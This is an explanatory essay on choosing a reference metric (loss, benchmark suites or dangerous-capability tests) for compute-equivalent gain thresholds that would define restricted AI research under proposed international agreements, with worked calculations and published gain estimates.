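# Choosing the metric for compute-equivalent thresholds on restricted AI research

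## Research limits defined by measured gain, and the metric they need

A compute-equivalent threshold is one possible rule for deciding which artificial-intelligence research an international agreement would restrict. It classifies techniques by effect rather than by subject. A new training method is restricted if it improves models as much as some stated multiple of extra computing power would. Several proposals for halting or slowing frontier AI (the most capable systems of their day) would limit research as well as computing power, so they need a way to define which research is restricted. A multiple can define this only once somebody has decided how to measure improvement, because researchers can measure a model's quality in several ways that give different results.

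### Why limit research as well as compute

Proposals of this kind often start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators can estimate it before a run begins and check it by monitoring the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, would ideally cap capability itself. But nobody knows what a model can do until it is trained, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that by then it may be too late to contain the model.

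MIRI's own proposed caps on training compute are low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the proposed cap on training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals, lists three others with a hard cap on training compute, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27.

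Better algorithms weaken a compute cap, whatever its level. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, an unmonitored run just under 10^22 FLOP would match a run at 10^24 FLOP that used the methods of the starting date. A single invention can provide much of this gain at once. Ho's group credits the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in compute, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The average rate is uncertain. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached, might be 60-fold a year, which would close the same gap in about fourteen months.

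Testing a research idea takes chips, but many past innovations needed too few for even a strict compute cap to have blocked them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in the main training of two open model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the operations behind the experiments in each original paper. A cap on total operations at the level that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a hardware cap of eight H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they produce a mathematically identical result more efficiently.

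These figures leave out failed attempts and later large-scale checks, so the total compute used was higher. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. Barnett also found that the compute behind a typical innovation was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the median would reach roughly 10^24 FLOP by 2028, excluding innovations that need almost no training, and caps near that level might then slow research. For innovations already in use, though, the evidence fairly clearly shows that much of the work would have been possible under a compute cap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly concludes that even a cap below the compute in common use would not pause overall progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

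This is why MIRI's draft includes the second kind of limit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also proposes one in its "Plan A", under which the United States and China would pause frontier AI research for a time, as Semafor's *View* reported in July 2026.

### What the drafts restrict

MIRI has published two versions of the research limit. The earlier one is *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The clause sets no minimum size for the improvement, so read literally, it restricts even a change that cuts training costs by half a per cent.

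The agreement of November 2025 is narrower. Its Article VIII covers better ways of training general-purpose systems if they would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computational resources that developers need for such systems. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Neither the article nor the agreement's definitions give a number or metric for "significantly" or "dramatically". A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body would interpret the boundary, answer researchers' questions about it and revise it as conditions change.

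Scher and colleagues' defence of their FLOP limits is also a good argument against leaving the matter to a committee, even though a committee could respond to techniques that no drafter foresaw. They point out that quantitative caps prevent disputes over how to read qualitative language, and they cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The same argument applies to research, where individuals have more at stake. The proposed agreement obliges each state to penalise restricted research, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks prison sentences plausible. A researcher who risks prison would want to know in advance whether a 20 per cent saving counts as dramatic.

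Scher examines how governments could verify a ban but calls the question of which research it should cover "out of scope for this paper". *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same agreement, describes the restricted field broadly as research that would undermine the regime, such as work on "general-purpose AI capabilities". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) refers to "certain sensitive areas".

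### Replacing the adverb with a number

Researchers already have a unit that could serve as the metric for these limits, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which baseline training compute would have to grow to match what a new technique achieves. To measure it, researchers train several models with a fixed method, the baseline recipe, using different amounts of compute, and plot their test scores against compute to get the baseline curve. They then add the new technique, train again, and use the curve to find how much compute the baseline would need to reach the same score.

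If a model trained with a technique at 10^21 FLOP matches a baseline model trained at 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces this framework to Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) and extends it to gains that change with scale. A rule based on CEG would therefore have to specify the amount of compute at which inspectors measure it.

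A gain threshold is the CEG above which the rule treats a technique as restricted research. The technique in the example would be restricted under a threshold of 3 but not under a threshold of 10. The earlier treaty draft in effect sets the threshold at 1, since it allows no gain, while the November agreement implies a threshold above 1 but doesn't state it. The CEG can cover both of the agreement's clauses, because a technique that yields a better model for the same compute will normally also yield the same model for less compute. Negotiators could still keep two thresholds if they took "dramatically" to be the more lenient word.

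All of this depends on how "exactly as good as" is measured. Even if every party accepts the baseline recipe and trusts the measurements, a technique that shows a gain of 5 on one test might show a gain of 1.5 on another and pass under a threshold of 3. The rule therefore needs a reference metric, the one measure used to determine the CEG for legal purposes. There are three main candidates.

- Loss, or average cross-entropy, measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text kept out of its training. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information on another scale.
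- A task suite is a collection of benchmarks in many subjects, from mathematics to law or programming, usually boiled down to one score.
- Dangerous-capability tests look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as cyberattack, weapons-related biology or the automation of AI research itself.

### What to ask of a reference metric

A metric should first be judged by how closely it tracks what the rule is meant to prevent. Under the November agreement, that is superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so every candidate metric is a proxy. In its discussion of forecasting, MIRI says that loss is "itself meaningless" until someone ties it to real-world abilities, and that a benchmark helps only if it matches real use, which MIRI calls notoriously hard to ensure.

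A metric must also show gains at the scale where testing new methods is legal. That scale is well below the ban at 10^24 FLOP, because monitored runs may use only methods from an approved list. A declarant (the researcher, company or state whose technique is up for classification) would therefore have to test a new method below 10^22 FLOP, unless the coalition's technical body made an exception. Inventors can evidently work in that range. Barnett puts the experiments behind AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, at 1.76 × 10^19 FLOP and those behind the transformer at 4 × 10^19. Both figures are hundreds of times smaller than 10^22 FLOP, and each covers all of a paper's experiments, whereas the agreement counts each run separately.

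It is less certain that a test can detect the gain at that scale. Scher and colleagues regard models trained at 10^22 FLOP as innocuous so far, and such models may score at the floor of a hard test, where better models don't score visibly better. Small runs can also mislead. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas look good in small experiments but scale poorly, and evidence that several of the most important innovations give different gains at different scales. No metric entirely removes that problem, but some allow firmer extrapolation than others.

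Generality matters because of the exemption for applied work. The metric should distinguish techniques that improve models generally from those that improve them in only one field, and it should work for very different kinds of technique, from a new architecture to a method applied after the main training run. This requirement can conflict with relevance, because some of the abilities that governments fear most are narrow.

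Manipulation is another problem. A declarant under this rule wants a low score on the metric that counts, whereas AI developers normally want high scores, and much of the existing worry about benchmarks is about inflated ones. The declarant also controls many of the choices that affect the score, including what data to use, when to stop training, and how hard to try to get the model to perform well during the test.

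The last considerations are cost and safety. MIRI estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so one at 10^22 should cost about ten thousand. Sixteen H100s can finish the smaller run in about a week. A baseline curve takes several such runs, some of them larger than the run under test. To measure a gain of 5 directly for a technique tried at 10^22 FLOP, inspectors need a baseline model trained at 5 × 10^22, which the agreement allows with approval. Measuring the same gain for a technique tried at 5 × 10^23 would require a baseline run large enough to be banned. Scoring adds little to the cost if the metric is loss, but could add a lot if the tests need human experts. Tests of dangerous abilities also require someone to hold hazardous material and, if the technique works, to create a model that can use it.

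### Four techniques as test cases

The November agreement's definition of methods used to create frontier models includes optimisers, data curation and reinforcement-learning algorithms. Four techniques of these kinds make useful test cases because they improve models in different ways.

The first example is a better optimiser. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data (AdamW is one). A better one lets the model learn more from the same number of operations, whatever the subject of the data. This is a straightforward case of algorithmic progress, and if the saving is large, it clearly falls under the clause on computational resources.

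Reinforcement learning for longer reasoning is part of post-training, which developers do after a model's main training run. They give the model problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones, and the model learns to write out more reasoning before it answers. Part of the benefit appears only when the finished model uses extra compute on each question. Scher and colleagues name future innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference (running a finished model) as a major risk to their agreement. Barnett left post-training out of his catalogue, so his figures do not show how much compute someone would need to invent the next such method. A declarant would have more room to test one, however, because by mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the agreement would let people keep using them and, within limits, train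 them further.

Fine-tuning on cleaned mathematics text also starts from a finished model. The developer collects mathematical writing, removes errors, duplicates and garbled formulas, and continues training the model on what is left. The gain comes from the data, since the algorithm doesn't change. The model may become much better at mathematics and hardly better at anything else. It is unclear whether the agreement's exemption for specific applications would cover this, because mathematical skill may carry over into programming and AI research.

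Adding specialist biology text changes an earlier step, the data mixture for the main training run. A developer adds research papers, laboratory protocols and reference works to the general text and keeps the rest of the training recipe the same. The resulting model might help with drug discovery, which Article VIII of the November agreement expressly encourages, but it might also help someone build a biological weapon, which Scher and colleagues count among the dangers of advanced AI.

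## Why the same technique shows different gains on different metrics

All four of these techniques would raise some scores more than others, so a single gain is unlikely to hold on every metric. Converting the gains to compute adds another difference, because extra training compute also raises some scores much faster than others. A technique can therefore add ten points to each of two tests and show a large compute-equivalent gain on one and a small one on the other.

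### The calculation

Let g(C) be the baseline curve as a function of training compute C, and let p* be the score of a model trained with the same compute and the new technique. The inverse function g^-1 turns a score back into the compute that the baseline would need to reach it, so

CEG = g^-1(p*) / C

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this definition in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run. They took the scores from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Where a paper tested the baseline at three or more sizes, they could fit a curve and invert it. More often, they looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain, which is why many of their figures begin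 with "over".

Both g and p* in the formula are scores on the chosen metric. The result depends on how steeply the baseline curve climbs, where on the curve inspectors measure the gain, and whether the baseline can reach the score.

### Slope

Over part of its range, a test score often rises by a roughly constant number of points each time compute grows tenfold. Call that number b. If a technique adds d points, the formula reduces to

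CEG = 10^(d/b)

Suppose a technique adds 10 points on each of two tests. On the first test, tenfold compute also adds 10 points, so the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 10. On the second, tenfold compute adds 30 points, so the gain is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. A rule with a gain threshold of 3 would restrict the technique if negotiators had chosen the first test and permit it if they had chosen the second. The same threshold allows an improvement of about 4.8 points on the first test and 14.3 points on the second.

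A flatter baseline curve inflates the gain, and the inflation grows with d because d/b is an exponent. If the technique added 20 points, its gain would rise from 10 to 100 on the slow-moving test, but only from 2.2 to 4.6 on the other.

Real benchmarks can differ by less than this and still put the same technique on opposite sides of a threshold. Epoch AI's data note *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that above 10^24 FLOP, tenfold compute goes with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, the figure is about 17, though the trend is much noisier. With those slopes, a technique that added 7 points to both would have compute-equivalent gains of about 3.8 and 2.6, so it would pass a threshold of 3 only on GPQA Diamond. The slopes come from many different models, and newer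 models tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute. With a single fixed recipe, accuracy might well rise more slowly with compute, so the same 7 points would correspond to a larger gain.

Davidson and colleagues use the same arithmetic in two of their estimates. Training a model to check mathematical solutions step by step, instead of judging only the final answer, added 8 points on a benchmark where about 200 times more compute had added 20, so they put the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8. LATS, a program that lets a model explore several courses of action before it commits to one, scored 39 points above an earlier program on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took an estimated ten times the compute, added only 15 points there, so they put the gain at 10^(39/15), or about 400. If ten times the compute had added 20 points, the same improvement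 would have given a gain of about 90. They describe the LATS estimate as very uncertain because it rests on two models. They also warn that a high gain may only mean that extra compute does little to raise that particular score.

### Level

A percentage score flattens as it nears 100 per cent, and usually has a flat stretch at the bottom too, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Suppose such a curve runs from 0 to 100 per cent and, at its steepest, climbs 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A technique that lifts a model from 50 to 55 per cent then has a gain of about 1.5, while one that lifts a model from 90 to 95 per cent has a gain of about 4.2. Both improvements are 5 points on the same test, but only the second exceeds a threshold of 3.

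*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes an extreme case of this in image recognition. An earlier study had found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a model from 2012, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that such an estimate depends heavily on the target accuracy researchers choose.

| Target accuracy | Estimated time for the required compute to halve |
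|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The compute required falls about threefold a year at 60 per cent accuracy and by a factor of roughly 250,000 a year at 88 per cent, with almost all of the difference arising over the last few points of accuracy. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to contribute little. Near the top of the range, old methods might need almost any amount of compute, so new methods get nearly all the credit. These rates are for a whole field and can't be read as gains for any one technique, but both are measured by comparing the compute that two methods need to reach the same score.

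Loss has no ceiling of that kind, but when a technique changes how steeply loss falls with compute, the measured gain still depends on the loss level chosen for the comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced in language modelling. It subtracts 1.9 from every loss, an estimate of the unpredictability in the text that no model could remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes.) A threshold of a tenfold compute gain would have permitted the transformer if the gain were measured at 3.4, but restricted it if the gain were measured at 2.5.

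The same experiments, however, found almost no change in steepness when the researchers switched between two common optimisers, or when they removed four later refinements from a modern transformer. When the curves are parallel, the gain is the same at every loss. The choice of loss may therefore matter little for a better optimiser, the simplest of the four test cases, though the experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters.

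When the curves are not parallel, the gain also depends on the direction in which it is measured. The formula measures how much more compute the baseline would need to match the technique. A rule could instead measure how much less compute the technique needs to match the baseline, and Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid. On the published curves, at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 25 times more compute to match the transformer, but the transformer could match the LSTM with about a tenth of the compute. (These figures use the paper's rounded coefficients, which give 25 where the paper reports 29.) The drafters would therefore have to specify which direction inspectors should use, even if they set one CEG threshold for both better models and models that need less compute.

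### Range

The CEG does not exist for tasks on which no amount of training would bring the baseline up to p*. Davidson and colleagues' examples include synthesising chemicals and playing Minecraft, which a bare language model cannot do at any size. It can do them inside a scaffold, a program that organises the work into steps and passes the model's commands to other software or laboratory equipment. Davidson and colleagues left out the gain for many scaffolds for this reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a similar problem for any training method whose performance levels off before it reaches the target.

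An inspector doesn't always need to know the exact gain, since the rule requires only a verdict on whether it exceeds the threshold. Suppose a declarant tests a technique at 10^22 FLOP. Under the November agreement, inspectors could get approval to train baseline models up to the 10^24 FLOP ban. If the largest of these still scored below p*, the gain would be over 100, and presumably over any threshold that negotiators would set.

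On a test of web browsing, however, connecting a model to a browser has an unlimited gain, which might be absurd because the connection may be ordinary software. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent program with another instead of with a bare model. A rule that followed this suggestion would include a standard scaffold in its baseline recipe.

The opposite failure occurs at the floor of a test. If the baseline model and the improved model both score no better than chance, p* matches the baseline at every level of compute where the baseline scores at chance, so the true gain could be 1x or 50x. The technique would pass only because the test cannot detect the gain.

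A baseline curve can even slope the wrong way. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, using published results for models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. On the mathematical benchmark Aqua, the larger baseline model did worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped down. The formula returned a gain of 0.05, which would make prompting equivalent to a 95 per cent cut in training compute. Prompting had actually raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, and Davidson and colleagues call the 0.05 figure meaningless. An inspector who applied the formula mechanically would have let the technique through.

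### Estimates from published results

Most of the evidence on how gains vary in practice comes from the survey by Davidson and colleagues. Several of the techniques they examined had scores on more than one benchmark.

| Technique | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | 1,700 on MATH; 67 on OCWCourses | 5 on GSM8k; 5 on MMLU-STEM |
| Teaching a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | Over 7 on question answering; none on translation |
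| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions; over 130 on three other benchmarks | None on many language benchmarks |
| Training a model to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 220 on TruthfulQA | About 13 on long-form questions |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE | About 2 on two question-answering tests |

Minerva closely resembles the test case of cleaned mathematics text. Its developers further trained PaLM, a general language model, on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, using about 10 per cent as much compute as the original training. They kept the symbols and formatting that formulas need, which standard cleaning tools often delete. The figures in the table assume that PaLM's scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Davidson and colleagues distrust that assumption because some of the results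 seem implausibly high. When Minerva also generated many answers to each question and submitted the most common one, the same method gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, compared with 6 on GSM8k.

Direct comparisons between models don't rely on the straight-line fit, but they still give different gains on different benchmarks. On MATH and OCWCourses, a Minerva model with 8 billion parameters beat a PaLM model with 540 billion, which had taken about 67 times as much compute to train, so the gain is over 67. On GSM8k and MMLU-STEM, a Minerva model with 62 billion parameters scored slightly below the same PaLM model, which had taken nine times as much compute, so the gain is under 9. Any threshold between 9 and 67 would restrict this technique on two benchmarks and permit it on the other two. With a threshold of 3, the choice of benchmark probably wouldn't matter, because even the lowest fitted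 gain is 5 and the technique would be restricted on all four.

The other rows need more caution. Toolformer's gains come from comparisons with GPT-3 and OPT, which differ from it in design and training data. WebGPT's larger figure comes from a stronger technique, in which the system also produced several answers and picked the best, so the gap between 13 and 220 doesn't come from the metric alone.

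InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is the product of two lower bounds, 30 for the human demonstrations and 130 for the training on preferences. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gain from combining techniques is usually smaller than the product of their separate gains. They also call the 3,900 figure overly optimistic, because the model was trained to optimise human preference and then tested on it. In all of this work, the original researchers chose which benchmarks to report and may have favoured those that made their techniques look better.

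Estimates for chain-of-thought prompting show how much a better comparison can narrow the spread in gains. Using scores from the PaLM models, Davidson and colleagues found gains of about 9 on some mathematics and common-sense tests and over 67 on a task that involves joining letters together. Some of these models were trained on too little data for their size, which exaggerated the gains. The later estimate, which failed on Aqua, used models that were probably better trained. On its other seven benchmarks, the gains ranged from only 1.2 to 2, so a threshold of 3 would permit the technique on all seven. But the later estimate also included fewer puzzles where writing out the steps helps most, so better training cannot explain all of the agreement between benchmarks.

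### Reasoning models

In August 2025 Epoch AI applied the same idea to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason for longer. Its researchers fitted a sigmoid to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the formula, with a reasoning model's score as p* and the compute of the model it was presumably built from as C. For o1, the first reasoning model, which was probably built from GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9.

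The estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value near 10. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest reasoning allowance, the gain on a mock mathematics competition (Mock AIME) was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. This difference is small compared with Minerva's, but if a technique had a gain of 2 on one of these tests and 8 on the other, whether it was legal would still depend on which test the treaty named.

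Drafters also could not correct for the difference with a fixed conversion factor between tests, because the gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5 for the GPT models but smaller for the Claude models.

Epoch also made a broader comparison of paired reasoning and ordinary models. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, they rose by more than five percentage points. Epoch's researchers suggest that reasoning training works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics. Many benchmarks consist of such questions, so counting the benchmarks that improved could make the technique look more general than it is.

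These numbers are rough. The Claude estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is its predecessor with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The models also write far more before they answer. Extended thinking increases Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times, and Epoch attributes roughly half of the Claude gain, in multiplicative terms, to that extra work at the time of use. A rule would therefore have to fix the output length as well as the test, because otherwise a declarant could lower the measured gain by limiting how long the model reasons, without changing the model itself.

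### Evidence from 2026

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment closer to what inspectors would have to run. The researchers chose a representative training recipe and body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. They used five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes.

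At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on OLMES, which implies a gain below 1, but did better on loss, which implies a gain above 1. The researchers suspect noise in the OLMES scores, since NeoX had beaten GPT-2 at the smaller budgets, so this case is weak evidence that the two metrics would disagree if measured accurately.

Training on the Pile, a collection that includes biomedical papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave much worse results on OLMES than training on an older collection of ordinary web pages. The researchers think specialist text may help little with the general multiple-choice questions in OLMES. They expect "very different looking numbers" on benchmarks for coding or problem solving, but didn't measure them. The specialist biology text in the test case could likewise show a gain below 1 on a general suite and a large gain on a biology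 test.

A much larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. It fitted curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the errors were below 2 per cent. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. Improvements in method over those years therefore raised attainable scores in mathematics but mostly not elsewhere. The study measures the combined effect of everything developers changed, so it cannot attribute the gain to any one technique.

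*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. Models from the same developer also differed widely. The paper gives specialisation in particular subjects as one possible cause, along with experimentation and the unpredictability of training. It covers a limited set of benchmarks and leaves out reasoning models.

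### Specialised techniques or an exaggerating conversion

The spread in these results has two possible explanations. Techniques may be specialised, so that Minerva's training helps far more with one kind of problem than with another. In that case, no metric will resolve the disagreement, and governments must decide which abilities they want to restrict. Alternatively, the effects may be fairly similar, and the conversion to compute may magnify the differences because some baseline curves are nearly flat. Drafters could then remove much of the disagreement by choosing a metric that rises steadily with compute.

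The best evidence that techniques specialise comes from cases with no gain. A technique that adds no points has a CEG of 1 however steep the baseline curve is, provided the test is not at its floor or ceiling, so the conversion to compute cannot create that result. Toolformer did not improve translation, InstructGPT did not improve on many language benchmarks, and reasoning models showed no gain on 10 per cent of benchmarks. These results therefore probably reflect real differences in what the techniques do. The mathematics result from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this.

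Minerva's largest gains are harder to take at face value. MATH and GSM8k both test mathematics, yet the fitted gains are 1,700 and 5, a ratio of 340. Measured in tenfold increases of compute, the gains are 3.2 and 0.7, a ratio of less than 5. Converting these back into multiples accounts for the rest of the gap. Specialisation may still explain some of the difference, because training on papers full of formulas could help more with MATH's competition problems than with GSM8k's word problems. But a baseline that improves slowly with compute would also produce this pattern.

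The fourfold difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is ambiguous in the same way. Epoch's researchers stress that mathematical answers are easy to check, which would make the technique specialised. They also note that ordinary models had improved slowly on Mock AIME, as they would if its baseline curve were flat.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by dividing each subject in one benchmark into questions on which models improve quickly as compute grows and questions on which they improve slowly. If the measured gain varies as much between these two groups as it does between subjects such as mathematics and law, the conversion causes most of the spread. If the gain is about the same within each subject but differs between subjects, the technique is specialised.

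Researchers could also check whether the technique helps the baseline model answer the same individual questions that extra compute does. If so, the technique works much like extra compute, and a single CEG describes it fairly well. If the technique instead helps with questions that larger baseline models still miss, it improves the model in a way that extra compute does not.

Training larger baseline models would test the most extreme figures. The gain of 1,700 on MATH relies on extending PaLM's trend line far beyond the largest PaLM model. If the real curve turned upward there, the true gain would be much smaller.

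Published results rarely allow any of these checks, because they tend to give total scores for a few model sizes. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues called for controlled experiments with one model family, the best use of compute at each size and benchmarks chosen in advance. Nobody seems to have published one that measures a single technique's gains on loss, a broad benchmark suite and a dangerous-capability test. By MIRI's cost estimate, three baseline runs at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would cost only about $11,000 in total. Models of that size could show whether gains on loss agree with gains on easy benchmarks. They might all score at the floor on the hardest tests, in which case that comparison would need larger baseline models.

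## Loss and perplexity as the reference metric

Loss can distinguish even between tiny language models, because the larger one usually predicts text a little better. The case for using loss as the reference metric rests on three claims: small runs measure it smoothly, models with lower loss are generally more able, and techniques that make models more able also lower their loss. The evidence for smooth measurement is good. The link between loss and ability holds fairly well among models trained on the same text, but it does not hold for post-training.

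### How to calculate loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all N tokens of the text:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10 every time, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. Its perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 10, the same as for a uniform guess among ten tokens.

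Loss per token is not comparable between models that cut text into tokens differently. A program called a tokeniser does the cutting, and longer tokens are harder to predict, though there are fewer of them. The usual correction is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

bits per byte = L × (tokens / bytes) / ln 2

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.8 with tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 3.2 with tokens that average five. The second model has a higher loss per token, but it needs only 0.92 bits per byte, compared with 1.01 for the first. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) uses bits per byte to compare models with different tokenisers. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) splits a closely related measure, bits per character, in the same way, into loss per token and a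 term for how much the tokeniser compresses the text.

A rule would also have to fix how much preceding text the model can use, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, gave every model the same 1,900-token window.

### From loss to compute-equivalent gain

As training compute C grows, the loss of a fixed recipe usually follows a curve of the form

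L = E + aC^−b

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because a writer's next word is not always predictable from the preceding text. The constants a and b describe how large the reducible loss is and how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

Let L0 be the baseline's loss at compute C, and L1 the loss with the new technique at the same compute. The baseline reaches L1 at some larger compute C′. Then L0 − E = aC^−b and L1 − E = aC′^−b, and dividing one by the other gives

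CEG = C′/C = ((L0 − E) / (L1 − E))^(1/b)

If the irreducible loss E is 1.8, a technique that lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.94 cuts the reducible loss from 1.20 to 1.14, or 5 per cent. If b is 0.05, the compute-equivalent gain is (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8. A 2 per cent fall in loss therefore gives a gain just under a threshold of 3.

An exponent of 0.05 is convenient for the example but lower than recent estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 0.093 for its own small transformers and cites two other studies, one with values from 0.092 to 0.106 and one with 0.154, though the latter used a different tokeniser and different text. The same 5 per cent cut in reducible loss gives a gain of only 1.7 at an exponent of 0.093, and 1.4 at 0.154. To exceed a threshold of 3, a technique must cut the reducible loss by about 5 per cent if the exponent is 0.05, 10 per cent if it is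 0.093 and 16 per cent if it is 0.154.

Most of the effect of the assumed value of E disappears if inspectors fit the curve properly, though E otherwise seems to matter just as much. The table keeps the two losses at 3.00 and 2.94 and varies E. In the middle column, b stays at 0.05, while in the last column it changes with E so that the curve keeps the slope inspectors measured at a loss of 3.00.

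| Assumed E | Gain with b fixed at 0.05 | Gain with b refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

A treaty that fixed b but not E would invite disputes, since raising E from 1.8 to 1.9 is enough to make the technique illegal. The value of E would barely matter if inspectors had to train baseline models with losses on both sides of L1 and estimate the gain by interpolating between them. It would matter again if the gain were so large that inspectors had to extrapolate the curve far beyond their largest run.

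Nobody knows the true E for natural language. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes 1.9. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) could calculate E exactly only because they trained models on artificial text generated from known formulas. The values for their three kinds of text were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat E as dependent on both the training text and the text used for scoring. A technique that improves the training data could therefore push L1 below the baseline's E, where the gain is undefined.

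### What small runs can measure

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, measured the gains from known improvements. His team at the University of Chicago's XLab added them to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and measured its loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size), rotary embeddings (which encode word order) and FlashAttention (a faster way to run part of the transformer) together gave a gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which mainly saves memory, had a training gain of 1.

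Researchers can use a very small model to measure gains near a plausible threshold, but the result depends on how they define compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists FlashAttention among advances that save time and energy without changing the number of operations. A rule that counts FLOP should therefore credit it with no gain, even though it makes training cheaper.

Loss also remains informative where benchmark accuracy doesn't. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured models' loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One model never scored above chance, but its loss still fell along a smooth curve.

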